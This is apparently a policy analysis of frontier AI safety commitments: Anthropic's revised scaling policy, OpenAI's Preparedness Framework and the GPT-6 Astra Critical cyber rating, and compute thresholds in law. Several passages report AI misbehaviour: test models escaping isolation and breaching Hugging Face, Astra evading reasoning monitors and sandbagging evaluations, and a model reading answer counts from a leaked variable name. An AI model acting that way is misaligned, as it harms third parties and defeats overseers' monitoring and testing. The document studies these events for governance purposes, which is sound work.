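| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
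| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained | To match or exceed the competitors' safety, and to delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

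The company would therefore still stop in some circumstances. But leads are short, so the first situation will be rare, and the second depends on knowing what happens inside every competing laboratory. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Karnofsky sees the terms mainly as a signal of good intentions, with little upside or downside. He rejected a stricter version, in which the company would pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were taking care. He thought this version might force a costly pause that nobody inside or outside the company considered useful.

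### The argument over the dropped promise

Karnofsky begins his defense by denying that a voluntary pause was ever a central aim. He says the original aims were to get companies to build safeguards sooner, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that none of these required an unbreakable promise. He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. People who have to carry out a rule they find unreasonable will also tend to follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

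He also argues that pausing alone would backfire at present. Some companies close behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity, and Anthropic would seem to be raising a false alarm because the evidence is still ambiguous. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he doesn't trust himself or anyone else to define them in advance.

Karnofsky preferred changing the policy to keeping the promise and using the escape clause when the time came. He thought the latter would teach other companies that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Staff would also have had two incompatible plans to work from in the meantime. He had been pressing for the change since February 2025 and wished it had come sooner, because a change at the last possible moment would have looked worse.

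Habryka objects to what Anthropic had let people believe. He wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not secure the model weights against state-backed hackers. Habryka had told them that such security was out of reach and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it, but they answered that he lacked the expertise to judge. He was right, and Karnofsky now largely agrees with him about what was achievable.

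Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose old comments Habryka quoted, replied that those comments had answered a different question. He said the policy had stated clearly when the company would pause, and the company had since changed it. Habryka answered that people who can change the terms whenever they like have not committed to anything. Other critics said they had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure itself, and that people had made career decisions based on that structure. Karnofsky asked who exactly had promised what, and said he had seen few specifics. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

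The written record supports Karnofsky on the narrow point, because the escape clause and the right to revise the policy were there from the start. Habryka has the stronger case on the wider point. An escape clause in a footnote doesn't excuse a company whose employees were telling people that the promise was firm. That reassurance helped Anthropic while it lasted, because it gave the company an answer to people who thought it should not be building such models at all.

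GovAI's assessment is mixed. Its researchers first reacted rather negatively but became more favorable as they studied the new text. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then invoke the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They liked the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of models used internally, and noted that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies would drop commitments too without matching its new openness, and that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem for dropping its promise should campaign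 harder for regulation.

### A second threshold, November 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0, and version 3.4 was still the current text in November 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with a pause if safeguards are late |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broader escape clause; case-by-case judgment instead of preset tests |
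| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for state weapons programs and AI research; no more duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider covered by level 3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust may demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
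| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for automated research, which it concedes in the notes to version 3.4 "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company as a whole can also cross it if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

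In the policy's example of doubling, the normal yearly gain is ninefold, because developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. At twice the rate, developers would make two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If progress accelerates by a factor of a, the yearly gain is 9ᵃ.

In August 2026 Anthropic's public Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate in the private version was less certain. The central figure was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, used one of its indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would produce a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at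 a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell the two apart. METR's own estimate, after 11 weeks of work inside the company, was roughly two, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. In the same example, that range corresponds to gains of 11-fold to 585-fold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's later findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by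 November. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and on 2 November it told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company changed this to say it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The determination rests on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on anything it has observed in a current model. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

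Anthropic's experience appears to confirm Karnofsky's prediction that honest assessment would become easier once a damaging admission had less severe consequences. Under version 2, Anthropic would have had to meet level 4 or stop. Under version 3.4, it has to keep complete records of its AI development and search them for threats, pursue long-shot security research, test its models' behavior systematically, and publish its findings with outside review, but its plan for this threshold does not include a halt.

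But other things had changed besides the policy. A company selling shares has a strong reason to be frank about serious risks, because hiding them from investors can get it into legal trouble. It may also gain by telling investors that its models are speeding up its research. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that skeptics suspected the warning was advertising. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build such systems, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while presenting self-improving AI to possible investors as their competitive advantage. If he is right, the people judging whether the line had been crossed were still under pressure, but now to declare that it had.

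The looser policy also requires outsiders to take more on trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, discussed the reworded thresholds under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". He complained that at several points the August report in effect conceded his objections but kept its conclusions. Readers who can't rely on the literal text of a threshold have to trust the judgment and good faith of the people applying it, and the quarrel over the dropped promise had made that harder for many readers.

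The Roadmap has had a better start. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers, by January 2027, as effectively as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It met the goal in October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A nonbinding goal can evidently produce work on time, though Anthropic chose one it thought it could probably reach and judged for itself whether it had.

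### Committing early, committing to these thresholds, or committing alone

Fixing a response in advance might be partly to blame. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy in under three years, which suggests that it could not foresee what it would need. But the level 3 commitment was also made in advance, and it worked fairly well. The company knew what the safeguards were, had time to build them, and could afford them. It had never defined level 4, so it had promised to act without knowing what it would have to do.

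The invented numbers from the worked example can separate the explanations. There, going ahead did an expected harm of 50 after a true alarm and 10 after a false one. Suppose now that safeguards like those of May 2025 cost 5 and prevent this harm. For the higher level, suppose that a long pause costs 45 and that a true alarm means a harm of 120. If the response costs c and prevents a harm of H after a true alarm and h after a false one, the rule breaks even when the share of false alarms is

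f = (H − c) / (H − h).

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented, true alarm | Harm prevented, false alarm | Rule pays if false alarms are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 safeguards | 5 | 50 | 10 | any share |
| Long pause, alone, if rivals add no danger | 45 | 120 | 10 | 68% |
| Long pause, alone, if rivals would do two-thirds of the harm anyway | 45 | 40 | about 3 | never pays |
| Long pause that binds rivals too | 25 | 120 | 10 | 86% |

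The last row assumes, as the earlier example did, that 20 of the cost of stopping is ground lost to competitors.

The vague trigger did not matter much for level 3, because the response was light enough to be worthwhile even after a false alarm. It is a serious problem when the response is a pause of uncertain length. As with trading halts and bank closures, a harsher response needs a better measure, but Anthropic had used much the same kind of evidence for both. Its critics could fairly answer that the harm is also far greater at the higher level. In the second row, that harm justifies a pause even if two in three alarms are false.

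Karnofsky's main objection is in the third row. If other companies will build the dangerous model anyway, a company that stops alone gives up a great deal and prevents little harm. How much of the harm rivals would cause anyway is a guess, and a company in the race has an interest in guessing high. But if the guess is roughly right, neither a perfect test nor a better definition of level 4 would have saved the promise. This makes acting alone the most serious of the three faults, though it defeated the promise only where the response required a large sacrifice, since Anthropic adopted level 3 without waiting for other companies.

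A company can therefore still usefully bind itself to measures that would not give a competitor the lead. GovAI suggests committing a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the Roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval before the company releases any model above a certain capability.

Binding rivals as well would make a pause worthwhile, but it would not make the tests any clearer. Every company would still want to launch its next model, and would therefore have the motive Karnofsky described for finding that the model had not crossed the line. Someone outside the companies would have to interpret the results. METR made an early attempt at this in the autumn of 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold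 information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern for a company with competitors, but the redactions left the public unable to check METR's conclusion.

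## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and other companies' frameworks

Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to pause when the conditions for OpenAI's own promise were met. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt in development when a model reaches a level of danger it labels Critical. In August 2026, the company announced that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It stopped some of the work, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

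### High and Critical models

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, but said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In September OpenAI judged Astra by version 2's definition of Critical, so version 2 was evidently still in force.

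OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people |
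| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Does research better than any human, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

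The last threshold is much higher than Anthropic's doubling of the pace, though the two companies measure from different baselines.

Before OpenAI releases a model rated High for biology or cybersecurity, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect any High model from theft during development. For a Critical model, it must have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to sell the model. In all three of the framework's risk areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

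The framework gives pages of examples of High safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring customers and checking their identity. It sets no standard for Critical safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Anthropic had similarly left its level 4 largely undefined. A commentary on the new version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called its structure more sensible than the old one's but said the framework was not "much of a commitment", because it generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

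Version 2 also removed the Critical trigger for persuasion, which a model would have reached under Version 1 if it could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed a response from society as a whole. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had to respond but thought OpenAI should still track the danger. Persuasion was also one of Karnofsky's six tripwires. A company that can remove a trigger can avoid having to admit that a model has crossed it.

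### Who decides

OpenAI rates its models on two kinds of evidence. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI checks those results with slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group then forms an overall judgment, so no score triggers the response by itself.

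The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Company leaders may decide without consulting the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

On paper, the people with the most reason to want a launch can override the trigger with few consequences. The staff who do the measuring may also have less standing than before. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, a few weeks before the Astra rating. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

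### From the first doubt to the release

Testing whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold can cause some of the harm that the threshold is meant to prevent, because the company has to run the model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a case from earlier that summer, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on some of its models to measure their full hacking ability, and the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

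The dates in the table come from four OpenAI posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or decided | Work stopped or restarted |
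|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Tighter security for research systems | Some reinforcement learning stopped for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Astra work stopped wherever it did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | It will revise the framework | Many Astra tasks still stopped; largest planned training run on hold |
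| 28 August | New requirements for training are in place | Largest run restarted; some small experiments still held back |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release | – |
| 3 September | Release | Limited set of organizations first, paying customers within days |

After a few days of worrying results, OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it said so publicly the next day. It took another 25 days to confirm the rating. The process lasted four weeks, from the first doubt to the release.

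OpenAI stopped only some of its work, and the framework was only one of the reasons. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the breach, which was not a trigger in the framework. The longer hold on the largest run seems to have resulted from both the breach and the framework. The rating's clearest effects were the stricter rules for Astra and the halt to work that didn't meet them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision more as a matter of discretion than as the application of a rule. He wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

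Rivals did not have to slow down too. According to the same article, Anthropic had just said that it did not need to pause for its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it kept most of any lead it had, because it was slowing down for weeks rather than years. This qualifies Karnofsky's argument against one company stopping alone, which concerned a pause that could last much longer.

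### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used the word "halt", but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August.

OpenAI can defend this by citing its own framework. In early August it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. Under the framework, the company should start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it must add protection during development for any model "forecasted to reach" Critical. OpenAI did both. It also announced stricter controls on the same day that it announced its doubts, and it stopped anything that did not meet them. If those controls count as a Critical standard, the condition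 for ending a halt was met almost as soon as the question arose.

This defense leaves the halt with very little practical effect. OpenAI writes the standard, so it can end a halt by announcing one. It also decides when doubt becomes a finding, and it made the finding four days after the largest training run had restarted and two days before the release, when there was hardly anything left to stop. OpenAI had not first published the promised update to the framework, which should have contained the standard. On 18 August the company was still saying it would revise the document. In late September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

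Still, under Karnofsky's standard form of an if-then commitment, a developer delays until the safeguards are ready, and OpenAI did delay. It also acted while in doubt instead of waiting for proof. Anthropic did the same in May 2025 but not in February 2026. If OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, a four-week delay followed by a release is roughly what the framework was meant to produce.

The evidence on the safeguards is mixed. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring were supposed to catch much of the rest, and OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated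 to security.

But one of the main safeguards was a system that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and Astra was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Version 2 of the framework requires the company's case for its safeguards to hold up even if a High or Critical model can undermine them. OpenAI answered that Astra had done this mainly when instructed to, and that in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is somewhat reassuring, but six days after the release OpenAI added a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), conceding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

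### A thirty-minute rule

OpenAI introduced a much smaller automatic commitment during the same weeks, and it may be better designed. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

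Under this rule, work stops by default when there is doubt, so nobody has to argue for stopping as a deadline approaches. A false alarm should do little harm, because the teams can restart the work once they have checked it. The rule resembles a trading halt in giving people time to find out what is happening, though a trading halt comes before the checking rather than after it. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work uses. The teams who respond to alerts also work for the company, so a researcher whose project is delayed may help decide whether the alarm was false.

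### How good the evidence was

OpenAI could not determine the rating from its automated tests alone. Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser's software. But OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, and in one task Astra failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

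The outside testing company Irregular was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "hardened" systems, so Irregular's result conflicts with OpenAI's unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened". Someone who read the definition strictly might have withheld the Critical rating, or at least delayed it.

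Later evidence favors OpenAI's decision. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The institute had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start, so the result measures what the models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do. The institute said it supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. So this was probably not a false alarm, though Anthropic's in May 2025 may have been.

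The biological thresholds look less reliable. For the Critical level, OpenAI used four stand-in tasks, three of them new, in which models predict the results of unpublished experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. But OpenAI said it was difficult to decide where to set the thresholds for the three new tasks, and it chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired two older tests. In one of them, some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name that the testers had left visible. OpenAI was open about these problems and expects to change the thresholds again. Revising them is scientifically sensible, but a company under pressure could use the same freedom to raise a threshold that a model was about to cross.

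### What other companies promise

OpenAI's promise to halt has a counterpart in an international agreement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. A company that could not keep the risk below its threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies set their own thresholds, and the agreement has no penalties. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025, and OpenAI (2025) wrote a progress report for the summit that pointed to the Preparedness Framework.

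Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the company uses early-warning evaluations meant to alert it before a model reaches one. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said that if a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, it would either put development or deployment on hold or take additional measures, such as more precise tests. The September 2025 version required the company to review its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing a model that had reached a threshold. For models able to speed up AI research, it extended the review to large-scale use inside the company.

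METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features that company policies share, but these commitments are seldom precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

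Nearly all the companies failed to specify capability thresholds at which they would pause development, and they generally gave no numerical limit on the risk they would accept. The study graded documents rather than conduct, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework. Mature industries are also a demanding standard for companies whose first frameworks were about two years old. But the finding about pauses matches what happened with Astra, where OpenAI had a named threshold for halting and no description of what would end the halt. Most companies are more definite about when they would delay a release, which is easier to promise because they can keep improving the model during the delay.

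### The clause on rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Under Google DeepMind's looser wording, from February 2025, whether the company adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

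A clause like this can make a commitment last longer, because a company that must either comply in full or abandon its policy may abandon it, as Anthropic did with its general pause. OpenAI's clause lets the company relax its safeguards on published terms while keeping the policy. It is also narrower than Anthropic's old escape clause, which could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. And it might discourage carelessness a little, since a rival has less to gain by relaxing its safeguards first if it expects OpenAI to relax its own in response.

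The opposing argument is that the promise lapses when it is most needed. A dangerous model without safeguards has already been released, and the clause allows a second one with weaker safeguards than OpenAI had promised. If every company had OpenAI's clause, they could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other. But a single company without the clause could lower the standard for the others.

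How much harm relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would do depends on whether people who would misuse its model can use the rival's instead. Suppose that 100 people want to misuse AI for hacking. OpenAI's full safeguards would let 5 percent of those who tried its model succeed, reduced ones would let 40 percent succeed, and the careless rival's model lets 60 percent succeed. If all 100 can get the rival's model, they will use it, and 60 will succeed whatever OpenAI does. If only 50 can get it, 30 of them will succeed, and the other 50 will have to try OpenAI's model. Relaxing the safeguards then raises the total from about 33 to 50. OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, so only the condition about overall risk would prevent the change, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

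The argument from substitutes fails completely for a model that acts on its own. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the damage came on top of anything other companies' models had done. A second company with poor controls on its training adds to the risk from the first rather than replacing it. The clause covers all the safeguards in a capability area, without distinguishing misuse from models acting on their own. Restricting it to safeguards against misuse would keep most of what its defenders want.

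When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models already on the market. The framework does not require OpenAI to publicly acknowledge this step, so a careless rival could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its own safeguards, not by the clause. The clause would have been hard to use anyway because OpenAI, like Anthropic under its own terms on competitors, would seldom know what protections its rivals had in place. The requirement to "rigorously confirm" may prevent the clause from ever being used.

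## Compute thresholds in law, and government action without a preset trigger

Anthropic and OpenAI both found it hard to say whether a finished model had crossed a danger threshold. Lawmakers have mostly chosen a trigger that is easier to measure, the number of computing operations a developer uses to train a model. A compute threshold can apply before the model exists, but it measures danger only indirectly, and it becomes less accurate every year. In June 2026 the American government, acting without any published trigger, made Anthropic withdraw two models.

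### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what a leading AI chip of 2023 could sustain, a cluster of 25,000 chips performs 10¹⁹ operations a second. The cluster reaches 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days and 10²⁶ in just under four months. The developer has to reserve the chips and electricity beforehand, so it knows which thresholds it will cross long before anyone can test the model.

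The count is also fairly hard to dispute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute has properties no other input to AI shares. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so an inspector could check a developer's figure against its hardware and power use, which isn't possible with ideas. People can still argue about which operations to include, such as those used to generate training data.

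### What the thresholds set off

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union and several American states have their own thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that lawmakers rely on thresholds mainly because they are an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

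| Rule | Operations | Status in December 2026 | What a developer above the threshold must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Revoked | Tell the federal government about its training, security and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
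| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California; large developers also register with the state |

None of these thresholds stops anything automatically. A company can release a model that crosses all of them if it files the reports and, in the EU, deals with the risks. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model, but officials have to make that decision separately. The closest rule to an automatic stop was the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule of January 2025. It would have required a license to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to many countries. The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

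New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally defined the developers it covered by their spending on compute, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It defines large developers as those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Any developer of a model above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the public has no right to see these reports. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident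 reports. According to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), Hochul has said that New York could also require something like an AI "kill switch", but this is only an idea so far.

The state laws do little directly to relieve a manager under pressure to launch, but they may do more indirectly, because a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. Davis Polk, a law firm, lists this among the main duties in New York, and California has the same requirement. A state might therefore be able to enforce a promise to halt development, such as OpenAI's. But the company still writes the promise, and in California it can change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A company that regrets a commitment can probably still drop it, though it must do so publicly.

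### How the trigger ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many models and tests on one numerical scale, so they could compare models from different years that were never evaluated on the same test. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table shows how the compute needed for a result that first took 10²⁶ operations would fall at that rate, and at the threefold yearly rate that Anthropic used as an example in its policy.

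| Years later | Operations needed, sixfold gain a year | Operations needed, threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

Efficiency used to improve more slowly, at least by one measure. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that matching a well-known 2012 image classifier took 44 times fewer operations by 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. At that rate, it would take almost four and a half years for a result that needs 10²⁶ operations to need only 10²⁵. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it takes about 15 months, less time than many legislatures take to pass a bill.

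Some of a model's capability also comes from outside its training run. A model can do better by working longer on each question, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. A weak model eventually stops improving, however long it runs. But a threshold that counted this extra work would depend on how customers use the model, so nobody could apply it in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can train a small model on a stronger one's answers, or can fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the original compute.

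All these changes produce missed triggers. A fixed threshold also produces more false alarms over time, because more companies can afford to cross it with unremarkable models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A false alarm creates some paperwork and takes up an official's time, so lawmakers can tolerate many of them. A missed model is more serious, because nobody has to assess or report anything.

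### The Claude models below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, showed how large the second error had become. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

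The word "most" leaves some uncertainty. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. The figures include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get them by leaving out the later stages of training.

Anthropic had plenty of chips. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the four-month run above would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Companies also need compute for experiments, generating training data and serving customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that over the previous year these uses had brought better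 returns than making pretraining runs larger. A law that counts the operations in one run therefore leaves out most of the computing that improves a company's models.

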